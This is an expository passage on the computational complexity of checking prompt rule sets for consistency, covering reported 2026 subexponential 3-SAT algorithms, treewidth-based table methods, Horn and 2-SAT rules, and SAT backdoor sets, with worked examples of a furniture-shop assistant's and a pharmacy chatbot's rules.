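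For a large formula the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm has to compute it at several settings of the dial. At each setting, the formula splits into smaller groups of variables that some summary numbers still connect, and the algorithm has to try the possible values of those numbers. OpenAI's model found a way to balance the time these steps take so that the total stays below exponential. The bound above comes from OpenAI's other method, which combines tables of numbers along a network and is slightly faster.

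### How large a rule set would have to be

The saving grows extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, a problem with n = 65,536 terms has log n = 16, and log log n and √(log n) are both 4. The exponent is then n × 4/4 = n, the same as for exhaustive search.

| Terms (n) | log n | log log n | √(log n) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 | n |
| 256 | 8 | 3 | 2.83 | 1.06n |
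| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 4 | n |
| 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 6 | 8 | 0.75n |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 8 | 16 | 0.5n |

With between 16 and 65,536 terms, the formula gives no improvement over 2ⁿ. Reducing the exponent to three quarters of n requires 2⁶⁴ terms, or about 18 billion billion.

These figures are only illustrative, because they depend on the base of the logarithms and on a constant that OpenAI doesn't give in its paper. Dias and Lima use natural logarithms, as OpenAI does. With a constant of 1, the formula then stays somewhat below 2ⁿ at practically every size. With a constant of 2, it falls below 2ⁿ only beyond 10³² variables. With 3, the threshold is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and with 10 it is about 10³⁵¹⁷.

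Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, got around this by working from the parameters OpenAI chose for its algorithms. The algorithm that achieves the bound above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The slower one, which uses the dial, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. OpenAI's algorithms therefore do the same thing as the naive method on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

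Dias and Lima also traced the constants through the proof of the faster method. They found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time stays above 2ⁿ until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. This threshold is higher than Szeider's because an algorithm can stop being an exhaustive search long before anyone can guarantee it is faster than one.

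Anthropic's algorithm has smaller thresholds, but they are still too large to reach in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the formula size at which its guarantee becomes better than those of the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, this happens at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, which Majdoddin's improvements lower to about 2⁴²⁰. Majdoddin also showed that, on 3-SAT in general, no algorithm in a family that includes Anthropic's can gain anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. As Majdoddin notes, both companies' papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

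So the refutation of ETH changes nothing for a developer with sixty terms to check. Anyone who concluded from it that checking rules has become practical would be making Young's mistake in reverse, by treating a statement about growth as a running time for a particular document. Even a proof that P equals NP might not make checking practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but on thirty terms it would need about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ steps for a job that exhaustive search finishes in two seconds.

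### Which results lose their support

The refutations matter more to theorists, who had proved hundreds of results of the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve this problem faster than a certain bound". These results are still true, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions.

Many of them concern treewidth, a number that is low for graphs that resemble trees and that also defines one of the easy classes of rule sets. In the Independent Set problem, for example, the goal is to find the largest set of points in a graph with no line between any two of them. Known algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth t, and ETH implied that no algorithm could have an exponent that grows more slowly than t.

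In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow warns that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their consequences false. Each has to be settled separately. One that turned out to be false concerns Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a graph into separate, fully connected clusters with at most k changes to its lines. ETH implied that solving it takes time exponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing, and so obtains an algorithm that beats this limit. Fortnow notes that the new algorithms bring no improvement for the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

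Other hypotheses can replace much of the lost support. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds survive, with a slightly smaller exponent, under a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. Under that conjecture, no algorithm can reduce the exponent for SAT to a smaller power of the input's length L, such as L^0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, since they save less than any fixed power. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts instead from a standard assumption about how hard it is to find k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. This assumption restores the treewidth bound for Independent Set almost unchanged, provided that one can compute the size at which a faster algorithm's savings would begin.

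The consistency check is still NP-complete, as it was before October 2026, because Cook and Levin's theorem and Young's reduction don't assume ETH or any other unproven hypothesis. The refutations also leave open whether P equals NP. Fortnow adds that subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, and the new algorithms are far slower than that.

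## Rule sets in which few terms interact

The consistency check is fast for rule sets of any length if their terms interact in a simple enough pattern. It isn't enough for each rule to mention only a few terms, as is probably the case in most documents that people write. The largest number of terms that any single rule mentions is called the interaction width, and 3-SAT is NP-complete even though its formulas have an interaction width of three.

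### Short rules can still form a tangle

Limiting how often each term occurs doesn't help either. Tovey proved in *A simplified NP-complete satisfiability problem* (1984) that 3-SAT stays NP-complete even if each variable occurs in at most four clauses.

A simple trick explains most of this. Suppose the word "customer" occurs in fifty rules of a prompt. The trick replaces it with fifty copies, one for each rule, and adds fifty short rules that make the copies agree. Under these linking rules, if customer₁ is read broadly, so is customer₂, and so on until customer₅₀ leads back to customer₁. Each copy now occurs in one original rule and two linking rules, and the new rule set has a valid interpretation exactly when the old one does. The interactions remain but are spread over more terms. The linking rules have only two terms, and padding them to three takes extra terms that occur four times.

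The limit of four is exact, because a formula is always satisfiable if every clause has three different variables and every variable occurs three times, as Berman, Karpinski and Scott note in *Computational complexity of some restricted instances of 3-SAT*. Any m clauses contain 3m literals, and each variable accounts for at most three of them, so the clauses involve at least m variables. By a theorem of Philip Hall, each clause can then be assigned its own variable, which is set to make that clause true. Berman and colleagues also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if a fixed number of variables occur four times and the rest three times.

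So short rules and rarely used terms don't guarantee that a rule set is easy to check. Treewidth, which measures how close the overall pattern of interactions is to a tree, is a better guide.

### The interaction graph and its treewidth

Take the prompt for a customer-service assistant at an online furniture shop. It has eight ambiguous terms:

| | Term | Reading 1 | Reading 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
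| a | "customer" | anyone who writes in | only the person who placed the order |
| b | "order details" | include the delivery address | only the items and dates |
| c | "confirm" | state the details | say only whether the customer has them right |
| d | "verified" | has logged in | has given an order number |
| e | "at once" | in the same chat | by the end of the day |
| f | "refund" | money back | store credit |
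| g | "faulty" | disappointing in any way | broken |
| h | "large" | over €50 | over €500 |

Five rules link these terms:

- {a, b, c}: The assistant must not state addresses to just anyone, so a, b and c can't all have reading 1.
- {b, c, d}: It may state an address only to someone who has logged in, so if b and c have reading 1, d must too.
- {c, d, e}: People who have to log in should get something for their trouble, so if d has reading 1, c or e must too.
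- {e, f}: Banks take days to return money, so e and f can't both have reading 1.
- {f, g, h}: A manager approves large refunds, and the shop wants more of these checks if it returns money for any disappointment. If f and g have reading 1, h must too.

The interaction graph joins any two terms that occur in the same rule. It consists of a strip of three triangles from a to e, then a single edge from e to f, then one more triangle.

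A tree decomposition covers such a graph with small groups of terms, known as bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Every term is in at least one bag.
2. Any two terms with a line between them are together in at least one bag.
3. The bags that contain a given term form one connected piece of the tree.

It follows that all the terms of a rule are together in some bag. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width that any decomposition achieves. For the shop's prompt, the groups of terms in the five rules can serve as the bags:

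{a, b, c} – {b, c, d} – {c, d, e} – {e, f} – {f, g, h}

The largest bags have three terms, so the width is 2. No decomposition has a smaller width, because a, b and c must appear together in some bag.

Because the definition subtracts one, a tree has treewidth 1. A ring has treewidth 2, and a complete graph, in which a line joins every two of the n points, has treewidth n − 1, as Szeider notes in *Parameterized Complexity of SAT and Related Problems*. Treewidth can be large even when each term has few neighbours. In a grid of 100 × 100 terms, no term has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 100, according to a result that Gaspers and Szeider cite in *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT*.

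A long document can still have a low treewidth. *Complexity of K-Tree Structured Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Freuder, 1990) illustrates this with the puzzle of placing n queens on an n × n board so that none attacks another. Every queen interacts with every other, so the graph is complete. But if each queen only has to avoid the queens in the previous m rows, the treewidth is m, however large the board is. Similarly, a prompt in which each term interacts only with the m terms introduced just before it has a treewidth of at most m, however long the prompt is.

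### Checking one bag at a time

The algorithm works through the tree one bag at a time:

1. Give each bag a table with one row for every combination of readings of its terms.
2. Strike out every row that breaks a rule whose terms are all in the bag.
3. Choose one bag as the root and work towards it from the ends of the tree. Before moving from a bag to the next one, strike out any row of the next table that has no match in the current one. Two rows match if they give the same readings to the terms that the bags share.
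4. If the root's table still has a row, the rules are consistent. To find a valid interpretation, start from that row and go back through the tree, picking a matching row from each table.

For the shop's prompt, the tables have 8 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 36 rows, compared with 2⁸ = 256 interpretations. Each rule eliminates one row, and every remaining row has a match in the table before it, so the rules are consistent. The example only illustrates the steps, since a computer could just as easily try all 256 interpretations.

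Comparing neighbouring bags is enough because of the third condition. Once the algorithm has reached {e, f}, the terms a, b, c and d don't appear again, so they matter only for which readings of e they allow.

A graph with n terms and treewidth w has a decomposition with at most n bags of at most w + 1 terms each, so the tables have at most n × 2^(w+1) rows. For 200 terms and a treewidth of 5, that is 12,800 rows, compared with about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ interpretations. The treewidth matters far more than the number of terms:

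| Treewidth | Table rows for 200 terms, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 409,600 |
| 20 | 420 million |
| 30 | 430 billion |
| 50 | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

A laptop can therefore manage a treewidth of about 20, but 50 is out of reach for this method. (The main argument that no algorithm could avoid such growth relied on ETH.)

The matching also takes time. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability*, Samer and Szeider (2021) explain that a straightforward version takes time proportional to 4ʷ, apart from polynomial factors, and that a better algorithm reduces this to 2ʷ. They call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that may grow very fast with one structural number, the parameter, but otherwise grows only as a fixed power of the input's size. This is a stronger property than being solvable in polynomial time for each fixed value of the parameter. With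 n = 1,000 variables and a parameter k of 10, an algorithm that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰, while one that takes 2ᵏn³ steps needs about 10¹².

The idea is older than these terms. Dechter and Pearl (1988) described a method of grouping variables into a tree of clusters and published a journal version, *Tree clustering for constraint networks*, in 1989. Freuder then proved that if n variables have at most d values each, and their graph belongs to a family called k-trees, the time needed to solve the problem grows in proportion to n × dᵏ⁺¹. A graph with at least k points has treewidth at most k if and only if adding lines can turn it into a k-tree.

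Freuder's bound also covers terms with three readings. The consistency check is NP-complete for such terms even if every rule involves only two terms, but at a treewidth of 5, checking 200 of them needs at most 200 × 3⁶ = 145,800 rows.

This restricts where the hard cases in Young's theorem can be. The tables stay polynomial in size even if the treewidth grows slowly with the number of terms. If w is log₂ n, for example, they have at most 2n² rows. So if P and NP differ, any family of rule sets for which the consistency check is hard must include, for every constant c, some whose treewidth exceeds c log n.

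### Adding a rule between distant terms

Suppose the shop worries that strangers will claim refunds, and adds a rule that if "customer" means anyone who writes in, "large" must mean over €50. This rule links a and h, the two ends of the chain, and so turns the chain into a ring.

The old bags no longer work, because none of them contains both a and h. The simplest repair is to add h to every bag that lacks it:

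{a, b, c, h} – {b, c, d, h} – {c, d, e, h} – {e, f, h} – {f, g, h}

The tables now have 16 + 16 + 16 + 8 + 8 = 64 rows, and the width is 3. A more careful choice of bags, {a, b, c, d} – {a, c, d, e} – {a, e, f} – {a, f, h} – {f, g, h}, needs only 56 rows but has the same width.

No choice of bags can bring the width back to 2. Merging neighbouring points of a graph never raises its treewidth, and merging a, h, g, f and e into one point leaves a complete graph on four points (the merged point, b, c and d), which has treewidth 3.

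The same repair works in general. Adding a rule between any two terms raises the treewidth by at most one, because one of the terms can go into every bag. For the same reason, if a term such as "customer" occurs in every rule of a prompt, putting it into every bag at most doubles the size of the tables. Ten such terms could multiply the size by 1,024, so checking remains practical with a few of these terms or long-range cross-references, but probably not with fifty.

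### Rules that mention every term

A rule that mentions every term raises the treewidth more than a term that occurs in every rule. Suppose the shop labels one reading of each term as strict and adds the rule "at most three terms may have their strict reading". Every term then shares a rule with every other, so the interaction graph is complete and its treewidth is 7. The only bag contains all eight terms, and its table has 256 rows, one for each interpretation. For a prompt with 200 terms, the table would have 2²⁰⁰ rows.

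A rule can cover every term without making the terms interact. "Give every term its strict reading" amounts to a separate one-term rule for each term, so it adds no lines to the graph. The counting rule doesn't split up so easily, because whether one term may be strict depends on all the others.

A running counter solves the problem. Go through the terms in order, and let sᵢ be the number of strict readings among the first i terms. The counting rule then becomes a chain of small rules:

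- s₀ = 0
- sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + 1 if term i has its strict reading, and sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ if not
- sₙ ≤ r

Each link in the chain involves one term and two values of the counter. In practice, the algorithm can record the current count in each row of its tables and delete a row as soon as the count exceeds r. If the bags form a chain, as they do for the shop, this multiplies the number of rows by at most r + 1. With r = 3, the 36 rows become at most 144. For 200 terms, a width of 5 and r = 10, the limit is 140,800 rows. Where branches of a tree meet, the algorithm also has to add up their counts, which takes somewhat longer.

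The counter has to take the terms in an order that follows the bags. An order that jumps between a, h, b and g would link distant parts of the graph and could greatly increase the treewidth. *Structure-Guided Automated Reasoning* (Bannach and Hecher, 2025) presents ways to write counting rules that preserve treewidth.

The counter works because the algorithm only has to remember one small number about the terms already covered. Some rules require even less, such as "at least one term must have its strict reading", where the algorithm only has to record whether it has found such a term yet. This rule is a single long clause, and Samer and Szeider describe another way to measure formulas with such clauses, using the incidence graph. This graph has a point for each variable and each clause, and a line from each clause to every variable in it. A single clause with 200 variables makes the interaction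 graph complete, with treewidth 199, but its incidence graph is a star, with treewidth 1.

If the incidence graph has a decomposition of width k, one can split the long clauses into clauses of three literals so that the new interaction graph has treewidth at most 3(k + 1). The order matters here too, since careless splitting can make even the incidence graph's treewidth arbitrarily large. The guarantee applies only to clauses. For rules of arbitrary form, Samer and Szeider report strong evidence that low treewidth of the incidence graph isn't enough for a fixed-parameter algorithm.

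Counters need much more computation when the numbers are large. Suppose each strict reading costs the shop money, and the total must equal a given sum. The counter then needs a value for every total the costs can produce, and almost every interpretation may produce a different total. *Tractable Answer Set Programming With Weight Constraints* proves that checking the consistency of programs made of such weighted rules is NP-complete even when the treewidth of the incidence graph is 1. The check becomes tractable again if the bounds in the rules are also small. A limit of ten strict readings therefore doesn't make checking intractable, but a budget with fifty-digit prices might.

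### Counting interpretations and checking uniqueness

The same tables can also give the number of valid interpretations. Instead of only striking out rows, the algorithm records how many valid combinations of the earlier terms go with each row. It adds these numbers up when it leaves a term behind, and multiplies them where branches meet. For the shop's original five rules, the totals are:

| Bag just finished | Terms still needed | Valid combinations so far |
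|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | b and c | 2 for 00, 2 for 01, 2 for 10, 1 for 11 |
| {b, c, d} | c and d | 4 for 00, 4 for 01, 2 for 10, 3 for 11 |
| {c, d, e} | e | 9 for 0, 13 for 1 |
| {e, f} | f | 22 for 0, 9 for 1 |
| {f, g, h} | none | 115 |

The last number comes from counting the valid interpretations separately for each meaning of "refund". If it means store credit (f = 0), all four combinations of g and h are valid, which gives 4 × 22 = 88. If it means money back, three are valid, which gives 3 × 9 = 27. So 115 of the 256 interpretations satisfy the rules, or 91 with the extra rule about strangers.

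According to Samer and Szeider, counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard for other classes of formulas whose satisfiability is easy to decide, including Horn formulas and formulas with two literals per clause. This means that counting them is at least as hard for these classes as for any formula.

For the uniqueness check, the algorithm makes a second pass, from the root to the leaves, and deletes any row that has no match in the parent's table. Dechter and Pearl point out that after such passes every remaining value is part of at least one solution. A checker can therefore look up each safety term in any bag that contains it. The rule set passes if the tables aren't empty and each safety term has only one reading left.

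Suppose "customer" and "verified" are the shop's safety terms. The prompt fails because the tables still contain both readings of each term. "Verified" means a login in 49 of the valid interpretations and an order number in the other 66. Suppose the shop then decides that "order details" include the address and that "confirm" means stating those details. In the only remaining row of {a, b, c}, "customer" means only the person who placed the order, and in the only remaining row of {b, c, d}, "verified" means a login. The eleven valid interpretations left differ on terms like "refund" and "faulty" but agree on both safety terms, so the prompt passes.

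The shop didn't need a new decomposition for this, because fixing a reading only removes rows. Dechter and Pearl recommend their method for this situation, where someone sets up the tables once and then asks many questions about the same constraints. They add that new constraints are easy to include if they don't change the tree's structure.

Courcelle's theorem extends these results to a much wider range of questions. It covers graph properties that can be expressed in monadic second-order logic, a formal language with phrases like "for every point" and "there is a set of points such that". As Kneis, Langer and Rossmanith (2011) summarise it in *Courcelle's Theorem*, an algorithm can decide any such property in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth. The consistency check fits this form if the graph has a point for each clause as well as each term, and its lines are labelled to distinguish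 positive from negative literals. The check is then whether there is a set of terms, those with reading 1, such that every clause has a positive literal whose term is in the set or a negative literal whose term is outside it.

The language also allows "for every" and "there is" to alternate. Young conjectures that realistic checks are PSPACE-hard partly because they might involve such alternations. But Courcelle's theorem gives a linear-time algorithm if the treewidth and the number of alternations stay below fixed limits.

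"Linear" can be misleading, because the constant factor may be enormous. The usual proof turns the property into an automaton that reads the tree decomposition, and Kneis and colleagues warn that very short formulas can encode NP-hard problems. Samer and Szeider call the algorithms that the general construction produces impractical. The theorem is useful for showing that a question is tractable, but somebody still has to design a practical table method for it.

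### Finding the bags

Computing a graph's exact treewidth is NP-hard, but the algorithm doesn't require it. The algorithm gives correct answers with any valid tree decomposition, though a poor choice of bags makes the tables larger.

*SAT-Driven Exact Treewidth via Safe Separators and Structure-Aware Encodings* (Krone, 2026) describes how to build a decomposition by removing terms one at a time. Each step puts a term in a bag with all its current neighbours, draws any missing lines between those neighbours, and then deletes the term. A common greedy rule is to pick the term with the fewest neighbours left. For the shop's prompt with the extra rule, the greedy rule removes g, then h, then f, and can then remove e, which produces the 56-row decomposition above.

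Samer and Szeider note that greedy rules can produce a width far from the treewidth, although it is often small in practical cases. They also list algorithms that guarantee the quality of the decomposition. One finds the best decomposition in linear time for any fixed treewidth k, but its hidden constants make it practical only up to about k = 5. Another takes time proportional to n times a factor exponential in k, and either finds a decomposition of width at most 5k + 4 or establishes that the treewidth is more than k.

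For exact answers, Krone uses a SAT solver to search for an order of removal that keeps every bag small. The method first tries to split the graph where this can't change the answer. In the shop's original prompt, it can split at "at once", because deleting that term separates a, b, c and d from f, g and h. The treewidth of the whole graph is then the larger of the two parts' treewidths. On a benchmark of 34 graphs with a limit of ten minutes each, the solver finished more graphs with splitting than without it, though the worst case is still exponential.

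The splitting also matters for anyone who writes rules. If the sections of a long prompt share at most one ambiguous term with the rest, and form no rings, the prompt's treewidth is the highest treewidth of any single section, so adding a hundred more sections of the same kind doesn't raise it.

If the best available decomposition is still too wide, Freuder suggests removing constraints until the structure is simple enough. For a rule set, this gives a partial test. If the remaining rules are inconsistent, so is the full set. If they have a valid interpretation, the checker can try it on the rules it left out. If it satisfies those too, the full set is consistent. If it doesn't, the full set may still be consistent, because another interpretation might satisfy every rule.

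A high treewidth proves only that this method is slow, not that the rule set is hard to check. If every line of the 100 × 100 grid stands for a rule about two terms with two readings each, the rules form a 2-SAT formula, and a computer can check them almost instantly despite the treewidth of 100. Samer and Szeider point out that Horn formulas, which are just as easy to check, can have arbitrarily large treewidth. SAT solvers also handle many industrial formulas whose treewidth is far too high for tables.

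## Rule sets settled by a few key terms

Some rule sets are easy to check no matter how densely their terms interact, because every rule has a convenient form. Others become easy to check once someone decides how to read a few key terms.

### Horn rules and unit propagation

Suppose a software company sells pharmacies a chatbot with these rules:

1. Give the usual dose of any medicine a user asks about.
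2. A reply that gives a dose must state the daily maximum.
3. A reply that gives a dose and a daily maximum must quote the leaflet they come from.
4. A reply that quotes a leaflet can't be a single sentence.

A term can be a yes-or-no question about a request or a reply as well as an ambiguous word, with "yes" as reading 1 and "no" as reading 0. Let d, x, q and o stand for giving a dose, stating the maximum, quoting the leaflet and answering in one sentence. The rules become

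(d) ∧ (¬d ∨ x) ∧ (¬d ∨ ¬x ∨ q) ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬o)

All four are Horn rules, meaning each has at most one positive literal, so a computer can check them by unit propagation. It finds a clause with only one literal, makes that literal true, deletes every clause that contains it, and removes its negation from the other clauses. Then it repeats these steps. Here d must be "yes", which shortens the rule about the maximum to (x), so x must also be "yes". It follows that q must be "yes" and o must be "no". No clauses remain, so the rules are consistent. If the company adds "always answer in one sentence", the rules become inconsistent because o would have to be both "yes" and "no". The company can then find which rules clash by tracing the steps that led to the conflict.

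Propagation can also stop early because no one-literal clauses are left. Each remaining clause then has at least two literals, at most one of which is positive, so at least one is negative. Giving every remaining term reading 0 makes all these clauses true, so the rules are consistent.

For rules with at most two literals, propagation needs a guess to start. The checker picks a term, tries one reading and propagates. Every clause that contains the term either becomes true or shrinks to one literal, which propagation then settles. If there is no conflict, the remaining clauses don't mention any settled term, so the checker never has to revisit the guess. If there is a conflict, it tries the other reading, and a second conflict proves the rules inconsistent. Faster methods exist for both kinds of rule. *Detecting Backdoor Sets with Respect to Horn and Binary Clauses* (Nishimura, Ragde and Szeider,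 2004) cites linear-time algorithms by Dowling and Gallier for Horn formulas and by Aspvall, Plass and Tarjan for 2-SAT.

### Schaefer's classification

In 1978 Thomas Schaefer worked out which kinds of rule are easy in this sense. Choose any finite list of constraint types for terms with two readings, and consider all the rule sets that use only those types. Schaefer proved that the consistency check is in P if all the types belong to the same one of six classes, and NP-complete if they don't:

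- Horn rules
- anti-Horn rules, with at most one negative literal
- rules equivalent to clauses with at most two literals
- rules that hold when every term has reading 0
- rules that hold when every term has reading 1
- parity rules, such as "an odd number of these terms have reading 1", which a computer can solve like linear equations

*Backdoors to Satisfaction* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2011) leaves out the parity rules because they don't correspond naturally to formulas made of clauses. Treewidth isn't on Schaefer's list because his theorem lets rules combine terms in any pattern.

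Horn rules and two-literal rules are each easy to check alone, but a mix of the two can be as hard to check as 3-SAT. Any 3-SAT formula can be converted into such a mix. Each term x gets an opposite, x′, and the rules (x ∨ x′) and (¬x ∨ ¬x′) ensure that exactly one of them has reading 1. Each positive literal in the original clauses is then replaced with the negation of its opposite, so (x ∨ y ∨ z) becomes (¬x′ ∨ ¬y′ ∨ ¬z′), which is a Horn rule. The new rule set contains only Horn rules and two-literal rules, but checking it is as hard as checking the original formula.

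### Weak and strong backdoor sets

Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced backdoor sets in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (2003) to explain why solvers do so well on practical problems. Their definition depends on a "sub-solver", a polynomial-time procedure that either decides a formula correctly or rejects it as outside its range. One example is an algorithm for Horn rules.

A set of terms is a strong backdoor set if the sub-solver can decide the remaining rules for *every* choice of readings for those terms. It is a weak backdoor set if at least *one* choice leaves rules for which the sub-solver finds a valid interpretation. Weak backdoor sets therefore exist only for consistent rule sets.

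With a strong set of k terms, the consistency check is simple:

1. Choose one of the 2ᵏ combinations of readings for the key terms.
2. Delete the clauses that this combination makes true, and remove its false literals from the others.
3. Run the sub-solver on what is left.
4. If it finds a valid interpretation, the rule set is consistent. If all 2ᵏ combinations fail, the rule set is inconsistent.

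The uniqueness check needs a strong set too, because a rule set passes only if a search for a conflicting interpretation fails.

### Three questions about context

The pharmacy chatbot's rules become more complicated when they depend on who is asking. Suppose a later version has these rules, in which the operator is the pharmacy that runs the chatbot:

| Rule | Clause |
|---|---|
| If the operator has granted permission, give the dose, unless the user is a minor. | (m ∨ ¬p ∨ d) |
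| Without permission, refer the user to a pharmacist, unless the request is urgent. | (p ∨ u ∨ r) |
| Never give a minor a dose. | (¬m ∨ ¬d) |
| If the request is urgent, give the emergency number. | (¬u ∨ e) |
| A reply with the emergency number can't contain a dose. | (¬e ∨ ¬d) |
| If a reply gives a dose and the user takes another medicine, warn about interactions. | (¬d ∨ ¬o ∨ w) |

The letters m, p and u stand for whether the user is a minor, whether the operator has granted permission, and whether the request is urgent. The two "unless" rules aren't Horn rules, because one has two positive literals and the other has three. Once m, p and u are fixed, every remaining clause has at most one positive literal. The three variables therefore form a strong backdoor set, and eight runs of unit propagation, one for each combination of answers, are enough to check whether the rules can all be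 satisfied together.

When an adult with the operator's permission asks a routine question, the rules require the chatbot to give the dose and leave out the emergency number, and nothing conflicts. If the question is urgent, the chatbot has to give both the dose and the emergency number, which the fifth rule forbids. The other six combinations are consistent.

A rule set passes the consistency check if at least one combination is consistent. But the company can't choose whether its users are minors, so it needs a permissible reply in all eight situations. The same eight runs also check this and identify the one situation in which the chatbot can't comply.

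The company could add ten thousand more rules and still need only eight runs, as long as each new rule has at most one positive literal apart from m, p and u. Each run takes time proportional to the length of the rules. When a real request arrives, its context determines which of the eight cases applies, so the chatbot needs only one run.

### Finding the key terms

Trying every possible set of key terms would be slow, because a thousand terms contain about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. For Horn rules, a much faster method starts by drawing a line between any two terms that both occur positively in the same clause. In the pharmacy's rules, a line joins m to d, and p, u and r form a triangle.

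A strong backdoor set to Horn rules is then a vertex cover of this graph, meaning a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. If the set missed both ends of a line, some readings of the key terms would not make the corresponding clause true and would leave it with two positive literals, more than a Horn clause allows. The line m–d needs one key term and the triangle needs two, so the pharmacy needs at least three. The set {d, p, r} would also work, but m, p and u are more convenient because the chatbot can find out their values before it replies.

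Nishimura and colleagues turned this into a search. Their algorithm picks a clause with two positive literals and tries adding each of the two terms to the set in turn. It then deletes the chosen term from all clauses and continues until only Horn rules remain or the set reaches k terms. This takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the length of the rules. When the goal is to leave only two-literal rules, the algorithm picks three terms from a longer clause, at least one of which must be in the set, so the factor is 3ᵏ. With k = 10, the factor is 1,024 for Horn rules and 59,049 for two-literal rules.

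Finding the *smallest* set is NP-complete for both kinds of rule. But a checker can quickly find a Horn set with at most twice as many terms as the smallest. It picks any uncovered line, adds both its ends to the set, and repeats until every line is covered. For the pharmacy, this could give {m, d, p, u}, which would need sixteen runs instead of eight.

### Which sets can be found efficiently

Whether a computer can find small backdoor sets efficiently depends on which easy class they lead to. The table shows whether finding a strong set of k terms is fixed-parameter tractable for rules made of clauses.

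| What remains after fixing the key terms | Tractable to find? |
|---|---|
| Horn rules | Yes |
| Two-literal rules | Yes |
| Horn rules for some readings, two-literal rules for others | Yes |
| Horn rules for some readings, anti-Horn rules for others | Probably not |
| Rules that become Horn if someone swaps the labels of some readings | Probably not |
| Rules that unit propagation settles | Probably not |
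| Rules whose incidence graph has no loops | Yes |
| Rules whose incidence graph has treewidth at most t, for a fixed t ≥ 2 | Probably not |

"Probably not" means the problem is hard for a class such as W[1] or W[2]. These belong to a hierarchy of classes above the fixed-parameter tractable problems, and researchers generally assume that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. One reason Nishimura and colleagues gave in 2004 is that a fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[2]-hard problem would solve SAT in subexponential time. The algorithms of October 2026 already do this for clauses of any fixed length, which weakens that argument, but the assumption still stands.

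Weak sets are probably intractable to find for every class in the table. For Horn and two-literal rules, Nishimura and colleagues suggest this is because a weak set must leave a satisfiable formula as well as rules of the right form. A strong set only has to leave rules of the right form, which a computer can easily check. According to Gaspers and Szeider, weak sets for these two classes become tractable to find if each rule has at most three literals.

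When terms can have more than two readings, the number of terms per rule also matters. *On Backdoors To Tractable Constraint* identifies large classes of constraints for which finding a small set of key terms is tractable if the number of terms per rule is also limited, but says that limiting only the size of the set or only the number of terms per rule is unlikely to be enough.

Key terms also help less if the rules alternate between "for every" and "there is". Dreier, Ganian and colleagues (2026) note in *Solving SAT via Treewidth Backdoors in Linear Time* that such formulas remain PSPACE-hard even with backdoor sets of constant size.

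### How large the sets are in practice

Williams and colleagues measured backdoor sets in five practical formulas. They modified a solver called Satz-rand to record the smallest number of variables it had to set before its simplification procedure found a solution. In a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables, the solver had to set only 12. The largest of the five sets had 53 of 8,704 variables, and none had much more than 1% of its formula's variables.

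Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) later took measurements on far more formulas in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*, using application problems from SAT competitions between 2009 and 2014. They found weak sets for 306 problems, containing 3% of the variables on average. They also measured sets for a solver that may learn from dead ends and restart. These sets can be used to prove a formula either satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and they averaged 35% of the variables in 420 problems. All these figures are upper bounds, because the search may have missed smaller sets. They thought it infeasible to get a useful bound for ordinary strong sets.

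A small percentage can still be a large number. In a formula with 100,000 variables, 3% is 3,000, and nobody can try 2³⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

The measurements also don't show that practical formulas have small *Horn* backdoor sets. They count the variables that remain to be set by hand when a solver uses its own propagation, which can settle many formulas that aren't Horn. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot covers a hundred medicines, with three rules for each:

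- Include the long leaflet, the short leaflet or a link.
- If the user is a minor, include the short leaflet.
- If not, include the long leaflet.

With "is the user a minor?" as the only key term, unit propagation settles all 300 rules, because either answer determines a leaflet for every medicine. But each medicine's rule listing three options has three positive literals, so a Horn backdoor set needs two terms per medicine, 200 in all. A strong Horn backdoor set always works for unit propagation too. Sets for unit propagation can be much smaller, but Horn sets are easier to find.

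### Combining key terms with treewidth

A few key terms can also break up a rule set whose treewidth is too high for tables. Take the 100 × 100 grid again, with a rule for every pair of neighbours, and suppose the rules along the rows apply only to adults and those along the columns only to minors. This adds the term "minor" to every rule, which can't lower the treewidth. But once we fix whether the person is a minor, only the rows or only the columns remain. Either way, the remaining rules form a hundred separate chains, so two quick runs are enough. The example is adapted from Gaspers and Szeider, who use it to show that a backdoor set can expose structure that treewidth alone doesn't capture.

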